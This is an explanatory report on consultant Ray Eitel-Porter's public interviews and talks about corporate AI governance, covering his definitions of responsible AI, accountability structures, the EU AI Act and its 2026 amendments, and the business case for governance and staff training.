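# Ray Eitel-Porter's interviews, podcasts and conference talks on responsible AI

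## Who is Ray Eitel-Porter, and where has he spoken about AI?

Ray Eitel-Porter is a consultant and author who advises companies and public bodies on how to use artificial intelligence responsibly. He joined the consulting firm Accenture in 2013, led its data and AI practice in the UK, and later became its global lead for responsible AI. In that post he advised clients and designed the programme that governs Accenture's own use of AI. He left full-time work there in 2024. In 2025 Bloomsbury published *Governing the Machine*, a guide for organisations, which he wrote with Miriam Vogel, of the US non-profit EqualAI, and Paul Dongha. Much of what he has said in public since then has been about the book.

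He left Accenture to write and advise independently, according to a profile by the conference organiser IRM UK, *Ray Eitel-Porter*, which also lists him as a Senior Adviser to the firm. He founded a consultancy, Lumyz Advisory, and holds a research post at the Intellectual Forum of Jesus College, Cambridge. On the business podcast Arkaro Insights' *How to Use AI Without It Going Wrong*, he described his seat on the AI governance and ethics committee of the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, a body of about 300 people that handles complaints about local services. The software conference WeAreDevelopers' speaker page, *Ray Eitel-Porter*, lists him as co-chair of the UK government's Data Skills Taskforce. Because he advises on AI governance for a living, he has a stake in the claim that governance pays.

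The published biographies agree closely, probably because they are based on one text. IHRB's *Ray Eitel-Porter*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, credits him with research collaborations with Stanford, MIT, The Alan Turing Institute and Oxford's Institute for AI Ethics. IRM UK lists the same four in the same order, as does IAPP's *Closing General Session* (2026), part of the programme for the privacy professionals' association's 2026 congress. The three biographies together are therefore little stronger as evidence than one alone. IAPP adds that he worked on "the first AI bias and fairness tool", but does not name the tool.

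### What he means by "responsible AI"

Eitel-Porter acknowledged on Arkaro Insights that people often use "trustworthy AI", "responsible AI" and "AI governance" as synonyms, then explained how he and his co-authors distinguish them. Trustworthy AI is the objective, which he described as "people trust AI for good reason". Responsible AI is the range of practices an organisation uses to achieve it. AI governance is the people, processes and technology that put those practices into effect.

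Suppose a company wants to know where its staff are using AI. Keeping a record of every use is a responsible practice. Governance includes the employee in charge of the record, the rule that new uses must be added to it, and the spreadsheet that holds it. Even a well-kept record doesn't establish whether anyone has grounds to trust the AI.

Without the words "for good reason", a company could meet the objective by talking people into trusting a bad system. Later in the same conversation, Eitel-Porter warned against automation bias, a form of trust without good reason in which people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. His definition leaves open who judges whether the reasons are good.

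Three years earlier he had defined responsible AI differently. On 7 December 2022 the futurists David Wood and Calum Chace released an interview with him, London Futurists' *Developing responsible AI, with Ray Eitel-Porter*, and Chace wrote an article about it, *Ray Eitel-Porter*. Chace reported that Eitel-Porter saw responsible AI as "the implementation of a company's values with regard to AI". This view is attractive because a company should already have values, and so need not invent a new ethics for its software. But Chace acknowledged that no company has a policy for every ethical question AI will raise. Eitel-Porter's answer was a governance process that identifies the hard cases early.

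Under the 2022 definition, a company with poor values could be responsible by its own standards. The later definition sets a goal that depends on other people's trust and on whether they have reason for it. On Arkaro Insights, though, he still urged companies to align their AI principles with their corporate values, so that a pharmaceutical company might emphasize patients and a petrochemical company might emphasize safety.

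Eitel-Porter's reasons for avoiding the phrase "AI ethics" were reported by Chace, who also objected to it. Chace argued that bridge-builders do not need a separate profession of ethicists, and that philosophers have disagreed since the ancient Greeks about when people may lie or kill. He added that once someone frames a question as ethical, anyone who disagrees looks like a bad person rather than someone who has made a practical mistake. Chace wrote that Eitel-Porter "agrees with this diagnosis" and that it "partly explains" his choice of words.

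Another drawback of the term "AI safety" was that in 2022 it usually referred to the long-term worry that an advanced AI might have goals that conflict with ours and do humanity great harm. Eitel-Porter's work dealt with more immediate problems such as privacy, bias and explainability (whether anyone can say why a system gave the answer it did). Chace added that the word "responsible" helpfully suggests trust, but he didn't make clear whether this was his own view or his guest's.

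Changing the name does not remove the ethical disagreements. One topic London Futurists lists for the same interview is how different intuitions about fairness can produce different results. A lender, for example, faces an ethical choice between approving equal shares of applicants from two groups and applying one credit threshold to everybody, because it cannot do both when the groups' scores differ.

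Eitel-Porter has steered away from the terms "safety" and "ethics", but podcasts have used both when introducing him. The Responsible Business Podcast's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence with Ray Eitel-Porter* introduced him as co-author of an earlier book, *Ethics@Work*. In 2026, the Association for Computing Machinery billed him as an "AI safety and ethics expert" in ACM ByteCast's *Ray Eitel-Porter*.

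Two other terms recur in the later interviews. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content. An AI agent can carry out actions as well as give answers. On Arkaro Insights, Eitel-Porter used the example of a dinner party. ChatGPT can suggest a recipe and list the ingredients, while an agent could also order them from an online supermarket. He distinguished both from what he calls traditional AI, the machine learning that finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to make predictions.

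The 2022 interview came out a week after ChatGPT launched, and its background was traditional AI. According to Chace, Eitel-Porter readily acknowledged that much of Accenture's client work at the time was closer to advanced analytics than to AI in the sense of systems that learn on the job. His remarks from that year are best read with traditional AI in mind.

### The appearances

In one early recording, Eitel-Porter interviewed Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge and The Alan Turing Institute, for the *AI Leaders Podcast Series*, a show run by his employer, Accenture. The series began in 2020, so the interview dates from that year or later. Eitel-Porter had led Accenture's partnership with the Turing Institute, and his questions to a partner are weak evidence of his own opinions.

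Two other early interviews, Tech Radio Ireland's *AI with Accenture* and one on The Responsible Business Podcast, are undated, but both use his Accenture title, so they date from 2024 at the latest. The Irish programme's examples were recruitment and face recognition, which weakly suggests that it was recorded before generative AI became the main topic of such conversations.

The book led him to speak more often and with different people. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Ray Eitel-Porter* advertised a fireside chat with the book's authors at the Responsible AI Summit on Wednesday 24 September, a date that fits 2025, shortly before publication. A month later he was a guest on EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?*, the podcast of his co-author Vogel. The Arkaro Insights recording is undated, but in it he mentions speaking at the AI Summit in New York "last week" and exchanges Christmas wishes with the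 host, Mark Blackwell. The book was already on sale, so the recording dates from December 2025.

Four more appearances with known dates followed in 2026. The first was on ACM ByteCast, in a conversation that the American Medical Informatics Association reissued in March (AMIA, 2026). Next came *Ray Eitel-Porter, Co-Author of Governing the Machine* (2026), on The Road to Accountable AI, a podcast on how organisations govern AI. In August he talked about human rights with Salil Tripathi for IHRB's *AI and responsible business* (2026), and the IAPP listed him for the last session of its November congress in Brussels.

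| Date | Venue | Format | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 or later | Accenture, *AI Leaders* podcast | He interviews Adrian Weller | Exact date and transcript not established |
| 2024 or earlier | Tech Radio Ireland, episode 878 | Radio and podcast interview | Short description |
| 2024 or earlier | The Responsible Business Podcast, season 1, episode 2 | Podcast interview | One-sentence description |
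| 7 December 2022 | London Futurists | Podcast interview with two hosts | Topic list, article by Chace, transcript on the podcast site Metacast |
| 17 July 2024 | WeAreDevelopers World Congress, Berlin | Panel of four | 30-minute video |
| 24 September 2025 | Responsible AI Summit | Fireside chat with the book's authors | Advance programme from AI, Data & Analytics Network |
| 28 October 2025 | EqualAI, *In AI We Trust?* | Podcast hosted by his co-author | Transcript not established |
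| December 2025 (inferred) | AI Summit New York | Conference talk | His own mention of it on Arkaro Insights |
| December 2025 (inferred) | Arkaro Insights | Podcast interview | Full machine-made transcript |
| 26 February 2026 | ACM ByteCast, episode 82 | Podcast interview with two hosts | Summary, repeated by AMIA on 9 March |
| 12 March 2026 | The Road to Accountable AI | Podcast interview | Detailed summary with a link to a transcript |
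| Mid-2026 | Episode that Audible lists as "Ray Eitel-Porter: Governing the Machine" | Podcast | Name of the show not established |
| 27 August 2026 | IHRB, *Voices* podcast | Interview by Salil Tripathi | Audio and short summary |
| 19 November 2026 (scheduled) | IAPP Europe Congress, Brussels | Closing session with Daniel Susskind | Programme entry |
| Not established | CogX | Conference | Not established |
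| Not established | *The Business of AI* | Podcast | Not established |

The Brussels congress certainly took place and Eitel-Porter probably spoke there, but neither the programme nor a column written as it closed shows what he said. In the column, *A view from Brussels*, Isabelle Roccia (2026), the IAPP's managing director for Europe, reported remarks by the economist Daniel Susskind, who was also on the programme, but did not mention Eitel-Porter.

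### How far to trust the records

Arkaro Insights is the most reliable source for Eitel-Porter's words, because its transcript separates them from the host's. But the transcript is software-generated and contains errors. It spells Arkaro as "Arcaro" and, once, Eitel-Porter as "Idleporter", and it puts a heading about the risks of AI agents above a passage on corporate values. A misheard number would be harder to spot than these errors, so his figures need checking against other sources even where the transcript looks clean.

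The transcript is still far better than the show notes on the same page. The notes include claims that 95% of organisations see no return on their AI investments, and that 80% of executives think AI is core to their strategy but only 15% of employees agree. They also say that up to 90% of employees use personal chatbot accounts for work, a form of shadow AI, which means using AI tools without the employer's approval. Anyone who read only the notes might attribute these figures to Eitel-Porter, but in the transcript Blackwell brings up all of them, and he apologises in advance in case he has the last one wrong. The notes also give staff trust in AI before one training course as 25%, where Eitel-Porter said "around the 20 to 30%".

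Chace's article on the 2022 conversation is readable but needs more care, because it mixes reporting and opinion without distinguishing them. A passage near the end includes a complaint that a Google image search for British chief executives shows more women than the FTSE 100 really has. The complaint isn't attributed to anyone, though it sounds like Chace. It is safest to credit Eitel-Porter only with statements that Chace attributes to him by name.

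The Road to Accountable AI's summary paraphrases Eitel-Porter and attributes its points to him throughout. It gives his co-authors' names as "Miriam Bogle and Paul Donkhan", mishearings which suggest that somebody used an automatic transcript without checking it. Where the summary's points can be compared with his own words, they match well. In the summary, he argues that governance is no barrier to innovation, and that many multinationals treat the EU AI Act, the European Union's law with stricter duties for riskier uses, as a global baseline. He made both arguments in his own words on Arkaro Insights.

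The remaining summaries mostly list topics. According to IHRB's summary, he and Tripathi discussed the "oversight paradox", the idea that people become worse at overseeing AI as automation takes away their practice in the task, but it does not report how far either man accepts the idea. The Berlin panel's title and list of four speakers give even less detail, so only the video can show who argued what.

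Several of the hosts also had ties to Eitel-Porter. Accenture employed him, Vogel wrote the book with him, and he sits on IHRB's International Advisory Council. Wood, of London Futurists, had worked at Accenture until 2013. Blackwell mentioned no such connection, but he agreed with Eitel-Porter almost throughout and came closest to challenging him when he asked whether the EU had "overcooked it" with its AI law.

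## Who should answer for a company's AI, and what makes its principles binding?

Eitel-Porter supports AI principles but criticises companies that stop there. On Arkaro Insights he argued for basing principles on a company's own values, because employees who already know those values are more likely to identify with the way the company uses AI. According to The Road to Accountable AI's summary of his March 2026 interview, he holds that organisations can realise the benefits of AI only if they build responsibility into everyday business processes, rather than treat it as a standalone compliance exercise. The summary also describes a move in good practice from "static principles" to operational controls. His criticism is moderate, and the written records do not show him calling principles worthless or accusing companies of publishing them for show.

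His example on Arkaro Insights was the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, on whose AI committee he sits. Its first principle is that humans make all decisions. Investigators could not tell from that alone whether they may use an AI tool, so the organisation looked at how they work. A complaint can arrive with dozens or hundreds of badly labelled files, and the investigator has to put them in date order and work out who sent what before starting to read. Eitel-Porter thought AI was ideal for this sorting, because the expert still reads the material and decides.

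### From purchase request to ethics board

Suppose the head of recruitment at a retailer wants to buy software that ranks job applications. The retailer is invented, but the steps come from Eitel-Porter's interviews.

Somebody first has to notice that the purchase involves AI. The Business of AI's *Governing The Machine*, a podcast episode with Eitel-Porter and Dongha, recommends identifying checkpoints where people ask "does this include AI?" (its notes do not separate the two men's views). Procurement is an obvious place, since the retailer's buyers already check the price and the supplier. The episode's notes on Audible also advise companies to review their existing procurement, risk and legal controls "with an AI lens" rather than create a new bureaucracy. A procurement checkpoint would still miss AI that nobody buys, such as a free chatbot on an employee's phone or a feature a supplier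 adds to software already in use.

The next step is risk triage, an initial sorting of AI uses by possible harm so that only the riskier ones get heavy review. Eitel-Porter would start from what the system is meant to do. A head of recruitment may know nothing about machine learning, but she can say that the software will help decide who gets an interview. According to The Road to Accountable AI, asking about purpose also avoids giving people an incentive to play down the risk, though the summary doesn't explain how. Presumably a manager in a hurry would tick "low" if she had to rate the risk herself, but would have less room to distort her answer if she had to say what the software is for.

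Purpose is a weaker guide to generative AI, because people can use it in ways nobody wrote on the form. If the retailer had approved a chatbot for drafting job adverts, a manager could paste in forty CVs and ask for the best five. The Business of AI's notes recommend asking questions throughout a system's life instead of using a checklist at the end. This would reveal the new use only if someone asked again after the launch.

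The ranking software would certainly go to heavy review. Chace warned in his 2022 article that a system may inherit bias from the people who previously did the job, and can then apply it on a scale no human could. The retailer would therefore want to know whether equally qualified men and women get similar scores. For generative AI, Eitel-Porter's controls include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and technical guardrails, which limit what it can produce. He explained on Arkaro Insights that such systems are harder to control because their output is probabilistic and nobody can trace it back to a particular line of code.

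Tests go out of date quickly. The Business of AI's notes suggest placing standards beneath policies, so that a company can keep up with new technology and laws. The retailer's policy might require a bias test for every hiring tool, while a separate standard names the test and the pass mark. Specialists could then revise the standard without changing the policy.

Pass-or-fail tests cannot settle every question about an AI system. Hiring software might score men and women alike and still favour applicants with unbroken careers, which would count against people who had taken time off to care for a relative. Chace reported that Eitel-Porter advised companies not to leave such sensitive decisions to relatively junior people. Staff therefore need a way to escalate difficult AI questions, which in many companies go ultimately to an ethics board.

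Chace's article includes unattributed advice on these boards. The advice is probably Eitel-Porter's, because London Futurists lists recommendations for running one among the interview's topics. A board may be purely advisory or have the authority to decide, and it may include outsiders or consist entirely of employees. The article doesn't recommend one kind over another, but it lists diversity of gender, ethnicity, geography and lived experience as a key feature of a successful board.

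The head of recruitment can ignore a board that only advises. If the board has the authority to stop her, it shares the blame for anything it allows, which makes it harder to say who is accountable.

Richa Kaul of Complyance pointed to another weakness as a guest on The Road to Accountable AI, saying that many governance committees lack the technical fluency to question suppliers properly. They should ask where customer data goes, whether the supplier trains other clients' models on it, and what specific steps it takes to reduce hallucination (confident but false output). A board chosen for its range of backgrounds could accept vague answers to all of these questions. The Ombudsman's experience partly answers this concern, since Eitel-Porter stressed that the people who started its AI work did not have doctorates in data science, but added that they had a little outside help, which he called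 "very valuable".

Eitel-Porter thinks small organisations can follow much the same steps as large ones. He said on Arkaro Insights that a large corporation needs a workflow platform because hundreds of AI uses pass through it and someone has to check that people did the right things at each stage. For a small firm, an Excel sheet may be enough if one person is responsible for updating it. Ethics boards are harder to scale down. Bosse, Saidze and colleagues noted at the Berlin panel in July 2024, in *Responsible AI in Practice*, that large enterprises have the resources for them.

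A spreadsheet also gives a company less control than a platform. A company can set up a platform to block a purchase order until the tests are done, but a spreadsheet can only record that nobody did them. The small firm therefore depends heavily on whoever keeps the spreadsheet, and on that person's willingness to tell a senior colleague to wait.

### Who is accountable?

According to the notes to the Audible episode, which are in the host's words, the business owner is accountable for an AI system. The executive who asks for the system and approves its business case should answer for what goes wrong as well as what goes right, and should not leave the risk to the IT department, the lawyers or the supplier. If the head of recruitment took the credit for faster hiring while the legal department answered for any discrimination claims, she would have little reason to slow down. Being accountable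 for both gives her a reason to care about the tests, but also a reason to hope they find nothing, so somebody else should carry out the triage.

Running the governance programme as a whole is a separate job, and Eitel-Porter told Arkaro Insights that it doesn't matter too much where in the organisation its leader sits. A few years ago the leader was almost always a chief data officer or someone else on the technical side. Later, general counsels and privacy chiefs became involved and sometimes took charge, and occasionally the information security team did. He insists, however, that the leader must be committed and have a budget and enough "political clout" to make different parts of the business work together.

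He said the leader would ideally be someone responsible for a profit-and-loss account, who would see governance as helping to reach a commercial target. But he admitted that he finds it harder to get those people to step up. This admission matters because he argues that governance helps a business make money, yet the executives with the most to gain from it are apparently reluctant to run it. Accountability for a single system is easier to secure because the company does not need a volunteer. It can refuse to approve the ranking software until a named executive signs for it.

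Ravit Dotan, another guest on The Road to Accountable AI, argued that companies often understand what they should do, but have moved AI ethics into separate teams without power or resources, while incentives discourage engineers from raising concerns. Her account supports Eitel-Porter's insistence that a programme's leader needs budget and clout. She also complained that governance frameworks prescribe the systems a company should have without explaining how to get them past the organisation's own obstacles. Some of that criticism applies to his advice, since he says what a leader needs but gives little guidance to one who doesn't have it.

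The notes to the Audible episode suggest three questions for a company's board of directors: who is accountable, where the company uses AI, and whether its staff have had enough training to use it safely and well. Directors need no technical knowledge to ask these questions. A company that doesn't know where it uses AI can hardly answer the other two. But a board could get good answers to all three and still not know how much the company stands to lose.

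Walter Haydock of StackAware would start with that loss. He said on The Road to Accountable AI that organisations should stop doing "math with colors", his term for rating risks red, amber or green, and should assign dollar values to potential AI failures. One simple way is to multiply the chance of a failure by its cost. If the retailer put the chance of a discrimination case at 2% a year and the cost at $5 million, the expected loss would be $100,000 a year, which the directors could compare with the savings from faster hiring.

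Triage by purpose and harm is open to Haydock's objection if it ends with a coloured label. The company can use both methods, with triage to pick out the ranking software for attention and a price to help the directors decide how much to spend on making it safer. For a new kind of system, though, the 2% would be a guess. The $5 million also counts only what the company would pay, so it leaves out the harm to an applicant who never learns why she was rejected and therefore never sues.

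### Pressure from outside

Everything so far relies on a company's willingness to police itself. Mitch Kapor, the entrepreneur and investor, said on The Road to Accountable AI that self-regulation by large AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic is likely to fail because their incentives to accumulate power and wealth are too strong, and that external pressure is therefore necessary. Kapor was talking about companies that build the most powerful models, whereas Eitel-Porter mostly advises companies that use AI, so the two do not directly contradict each other. A retailer has much less power to gain than OpenAI, but it too has a commercial reason to approve its own software. If it builds on another company's model, its governance also cannot make up for everything that company neglected.

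At the Berlin panel, Bosse and colleagues said that companies that publish their AI principles let customers, employees and investors hold them to account, though the panel's published summary does not attribute the point to any one speaker. This accountability works best when a promise is specific. On Arkaro Insights, Eitel-Porter praised Nestlé for publicly committing not to create pictures of food with AI, a promise which one such picture would break. But he also said customers will find it hard to tell generated pictures from real photographs, so an employee is more likely than a shopper to discover a breach. Outsiders would find it even harder to check a promise to use AI "fairly", especially a job applicant who sees only a rejection.

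Kaul suggested that market-driven security standards, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, often matter more in practice than government regulation. A large business customer can refuse to sign a contract until a supplier shows that it meets such a standard. People whom a system ranks or scores usually have no contract to withhold, so the law matters more for them.

### Will the EU AI Act become a global standard?

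Chace reported that in December 2022 Eitel-Porter thought the EU AI Act would "probably become a de facto standard" well beyond Europe, as the EU's data protection law, GDPR, had. Eitel-Porter took seriously the fear that the Act would stifle innovation in Europe, but he thought it would not put European companies at a disadvantage because it would affect businesses all over the world.

Three years later he told Arkaro Insights that he had been "pretty confident" of this before the Trump administration and was now "less confident". He said the EU was under pressure from a petition by a group of European companies (about 150, he thought), lobbying by the United States, and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. The European Commission had just proposed changes that would "water it down in some ways", and he called it "anybody's guess" whether they would pass.

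He still expected the EU Act to have some global effect because running different rules in different places is expensive. A company operating across the United States already faces one set of AI rules in California, another in Texas and an extra one on hiring in New York City. Adopting the strictest rules everywhere may be cheaper. A couple of US multinationals had told him the week before that they would still follow the EU Act for this reason.

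Blackwell said Shell had modelled its policies on the EU's. According to Eitel-Porter, Shell and some other companies apply the stricter rules by default, but a country or region that finds a rule bad for business can request an exception. The company reviews the request and may relax the rule locally. Local managers therefore have to make the case for less protection, and head office has a record of who asked. How strict the policy is in practice depends on how many requests succeed, and Eitel-Porter gave no figure.

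By March 2026 he sounded a little firmer. The Road to Accountable AI's summary says many multinationals are treating the Act as a global baseline despite the uncertainty around it. He contrasted the Act with the deregulatory signals from the United States and questioned how much influence Britain's middle course would have abroad. The notes to his joint interview with Dongha on The Business of AI, however, say Britain has a genuine opportunity to lead on responsible AI.

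The EU's changes did pass. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, announced the vote and described the law's main provisions and risk-based approach as intact. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July. Its main effect is to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* and the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give these dates:

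| Duty | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Softened: no guaranteed level of knowledge |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change of date |
| Telling people they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No change of date |
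| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Four months later |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 | Sixteen months later |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Twelve months later |

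All but the last two rows therefore apply now, in December 2026. Banks were among the companies that welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), but they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August.

Eitel-Porter had attributed the proposed changes to political pressure. The preamble to the European Union's amending law instead cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026. Missing standards and lobbying could both have played a part, since the lack of standards gave companies a good argument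 for delay.

The Act was only partly "watered down." Training duties are looser, and smaller companies may file simplified technical documents, a change in the spirit of Eitel-Porter's spreadsheet. But the ban on non-consensual sexual images is new. Lawmakers also rejected the Commission's plan to stop requiring registration of systems whose makers judge them exempt from the high-risk rules, according to Cooley. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, objected instead that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had mainly given itself more time. If she is right, companies that adopted the Act as their baseline still have a strict standard to meet.

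The retailer's ranking software would fall under the postponed rules, because the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Under the amended text, a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under those rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, so a company that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to buy soon and leave the design largely unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline.

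So far the forecast has held only in part. The Act survived with its structure intact, which was in doubt when Eitel-Porter spoke in December 2025. The evidence that multinationals have made it their global baseline comes mostly from his own dealings with companies, and he has not said how many have done so. The Act already binds some of them, because it covers foreign firms that sell AI in the EU or whose AI output is used there. It would be a de facto standard only if they also applied its rules where no law requires it. According to the notes to the Audible episode, a single global rulebook is unlikely and regulation is expected to develop sector by sector, though companies could still choose to follow the strictest rules everywhere. December 2027 will provide a better test, because a multinational that starts using software to rank job applicants from then on will have to meet the Act's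 high-risk duties in Paris and can decide whether to meet them in Chicago too.

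## Does responsible AI pay, and what does training change?

Eitel-Porter gives companies a commercial reason to follow strict AI rules where no law requires it. "AI governance is actually the thing that allows you to innovate," he told Arkaro Insights, and he called the opposite view "completely wrong". He wrote the book partly because he kept meeting organisations that wanted to use AI but had read about it going wrong and were nervous.

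### The argument for governance

His reasoning starts from that nervousness. A company that fears an embarrassing or expensive failure holds back. Governance gives its managers confidence that somebody has asked the right questions and run the right tests, so the company uses AI more widely and gets more value from it. According to The Road to Accountable AI, he thinks ChatGPT's release sped up adoption but also exposed companies to unreliable answers and damaged reputations, so both enthusiasm and worry grew.

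At the 2024 Berlin panel, Bosse and colleagues made the more defensive case that responsible AI mainly helps companies avoid financial losses, though customer trust could also give them an advantage over competitors. The benefits claimed in the innovation argument are much larger, as a rough calculation shows.

Suppose the invented retailer's software for ranking job applicants would save $300,000 a year. After subtracting the earlier example's expected loss of $100,000 a year from discrimination cases, the software is worth $200,000 a year without governance. Tests and reviews that cost $50,000 a year and halve the chance of a case would save as much as they cost, so the retailer would be no richer, though fewer applicants would suffer discrimination. But if nervous directors would have refused to launch the software without those tests, governance earns the retailer the whole $200,000 a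 year. Eitel-Porter's argument therefore depends heavily on how many companies really are holding back AI for this reason.

### What the 95% figure measured

Blackwell, the host of Arkaro Insights, mentioned the best-known evidence on returns, an MIT paper in which 95% of organisations saw no return on their AI investment. The paper is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project. Its summary gives the same figure for organisations getting "zero return" from generative AI.

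Another sentence from the paper, quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), is about pilot projects instead of organisations. Just 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value", while the vast majority had "no measurable P&L impact", meaning no visible effect on the profit and loss accounts. This differs from a claim about organisations, because a company could fail with nine of its ten pilots and still make money. A tool that saved every employee an hour a week might also never show up in the accounts. Estrada (2025), who covered the paper for Fortune, described the successful 5% differently, as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration".

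According to *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025), the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. That is a reasonable basis for describing common problems, but not for estimating a failure rate across all companies. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, the technology analyst Raynovich (2025) called the headline figure "shaky" and accused the report of leaps of logic. Investors nevertheless took the figure as a verdict on AI as a whole, which was "not exactly what the research said", according to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025). At most, the figure suggests that few formal generative AI projects had produced a measurable profit by mid-2025.

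The paper's findings about why projects stalled matter more for Eitel-Porter's argument, and they fit it only partly. Most companies had already invested heavily in pilots, as Lichtenberg reported, so fear had not stopped them from starting. Their projects tended to stall between the pilot and wider use, which is where Eitel-Porter says governance helps. But the researchers mostly blamed tools that failed to learn or adapt to people's work, and put less blame on regulation or model quality. A governance process that required sponsors to state the return they expected might have stopped some of those projects early, but it could not have improved the tools.

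One finding counts directly against him. The researchers listed employees' ability to bypass their company's approval cycles among the attractions of consumer chatbots, so some workers evidently did experience governance as an obstacle. Risk triage should reduce the problem, since low-risk uses get only a light review, but even a light review can take longer than opening ChatGPT.

Better evidence would compare companies, or parts of one company, with and without governance. A simple survey would not be enough, because companies with ethics boards and trained staff might earn more from AI just because they are richer or better run. Success with AI could also lead to more governance, because a successful company soon has more systems to govern. A large firm could get better evidence by introducing its review process in some randomly chosen divisions a year before the others, then comparing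 launches, failures and money earned in the two groups.

On Arkaro Insights, Eitel-Porter relied instead on examples from individual organisations. He has spent years with clients and may well have seen hesitation that a survey would miss. But companies that hire an adviser on AI governance are probably more nervous than most, so his clients are a poor sample of business in general. He also sells this advice, as does Accenture, and he still has ties to the firm. The notes to EqualAI's *Governing the Machine Book Launch* (2025) call him an "Accenture Luminary".

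### Will customers pay for trust?

By mid-2026 the business case included another argument. According to the notes to the Audible episode, as machines produce more of the work, customers will pay for assurance that someone trustworthy has checked it and takes responsibility for it.

In *Should citizens trust government AI without transparency?*, an article for a local government magazine, Eitel-Porter compares AI systems to electrical goods. Buyers rely on an appliance's certification mark because it shows that the maker met approved safety standards, and he would like certified assurance providers to give AI systems a similar mark. The comparison helps to explain why customers might pay more for responsible AI, but it also suggests a limit to what they will pay. Once every appliance has the mark, no manufacturer can charge extra for it, and certification becomes a cost of entering the market.

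Two other guests on The Road to Accountable AI described more modest ways trust could pay. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, which makes AI video software, said his company never creates a digital replica of someone without explicit permission and moderates every video before producing it. He acknowledged that Synthesia had lost some business because of these safeguards, but argued that trust is essential for selling to large companies. Phil Dawson of Armilla AI discussed insurance against AI failures, which could encourage better governance. If insurers charged well-governed companies less, the difference in premiums would provide an estimate of governance's financial value that did not come from a consultant. Voica and Dawson both have products to sell, but Voica's admission of lost business makes his account more believable.

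Eitel-Porter cites Nestlé's refusal to create pictures of food with AI as an example of trust as part of a brand. He told Arkaro Insights that food is the company's "essential ingredient", so Nestlé wants customers to be confident that any picture of food is authentic. Liz Caselli-Mechael, Nestlé's global head of digital and content, said at a marketing event in Cannes, "You can't use AI when showing food and ingredients." Her remark comes from a second-hand account, *Nestle Strikes a Balance Between AI Innovation and Consumer Trust*, so it is weaker evidence than a published policy. According to the same account, Nestlé recognises that spending on trust may not lead to sales straight away.

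The refusal doesn't cover all product images. In June 2025 Nestlé (2025) announced a service that uses AI to make marketing content from "digital twins", exact 3D copies of its products whose packaging it can change on screen. A spokesperson said in FoodNavigator's *How are the food giants using AI?* (2025) that the company could use AI to generate new content "without having to constantly reshoot from scratch". The service complies with the rule if AI alters the packet and the background while any food in the picture is real, but few shoppers will know which parts of an image Nestlé lets AI alter. Nestlé developed the service with Accenture Song, according to NVIDIA's *Retail Reboot*, so Eitel-Porter's former employer has a commercial interest in Nestlé's AI images.

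Califano and Spence's *Assessing the visual appeal of real/AI-generated food images* reports an online experiment in which participants found AI-generated pictures of food very easy to recognise, though image generators have improved since. If the pictures become as convincing as Eitel-Porter expects, customers will value Nestlé's promise more.

### Why a licence and a training video are not enough

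At the AI Summit in New York in December 2025, Eitel-Porter heard Paramount's chief information officer describe a disappointing start with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. As he retold it on Arkaro Insights, the company had given everyone a licence, organised training, and set policies and guardrails, but staff used the tool much less than expected and the company saw little value. People became comfortable with it only after the technology team sat down with each business team and worked out where it could help.

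The story complicates his main argument. Paramount had taken the governance steps that should have given it confidence, and it offered AI to the whole workforce, but wide use did not follow. Eitel-Porter explained that many people lack the time to experiment, and some worry that the company won't need them if they get too good with AI. He gave no usage figures, so the size of the later improvement is unknown. The notes to the Audible episode likewise state that generic Copilot training is not enough, and that the value comes when teams redesign real work around AI.

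PepsiCo's approach to training may ease the worry about jobs. Eitel-Porter said the company runs a widespread programme for people at all levels and wants it to improve their career opportunities. The company also expects them to take good AI habits into their personal lives and any charities they help. He said the workforce welcomed the programme but gave no measure of what people learned or what the company gained.

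### The Ombudsman's half-day course

His most detailed example of training comes from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, a complaints body whose AI committee he sits on. It had good reason to look for faster ways of working. In the year to March 2025, complaints and enquiries rose 15% to 22,010, and the number waiting for someone to take them on rose from 1,645 to 2,740, according to the Ombudsman's *Annual Report & Accounts 2024-25* (2025). Eitel-Porter also mentioned pressure on its budget, though the government had by then increased its funding for 2025–26.

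The head of IT and an expert in deciding complaints led the small group that drew up the Ombudsman's AI rules. The Ombudsman's *AI Strategy* of April 2025 states that "AI will not make our decisions". Under this principle, humans make all decisions and AI does only tasks such as sorting case files.

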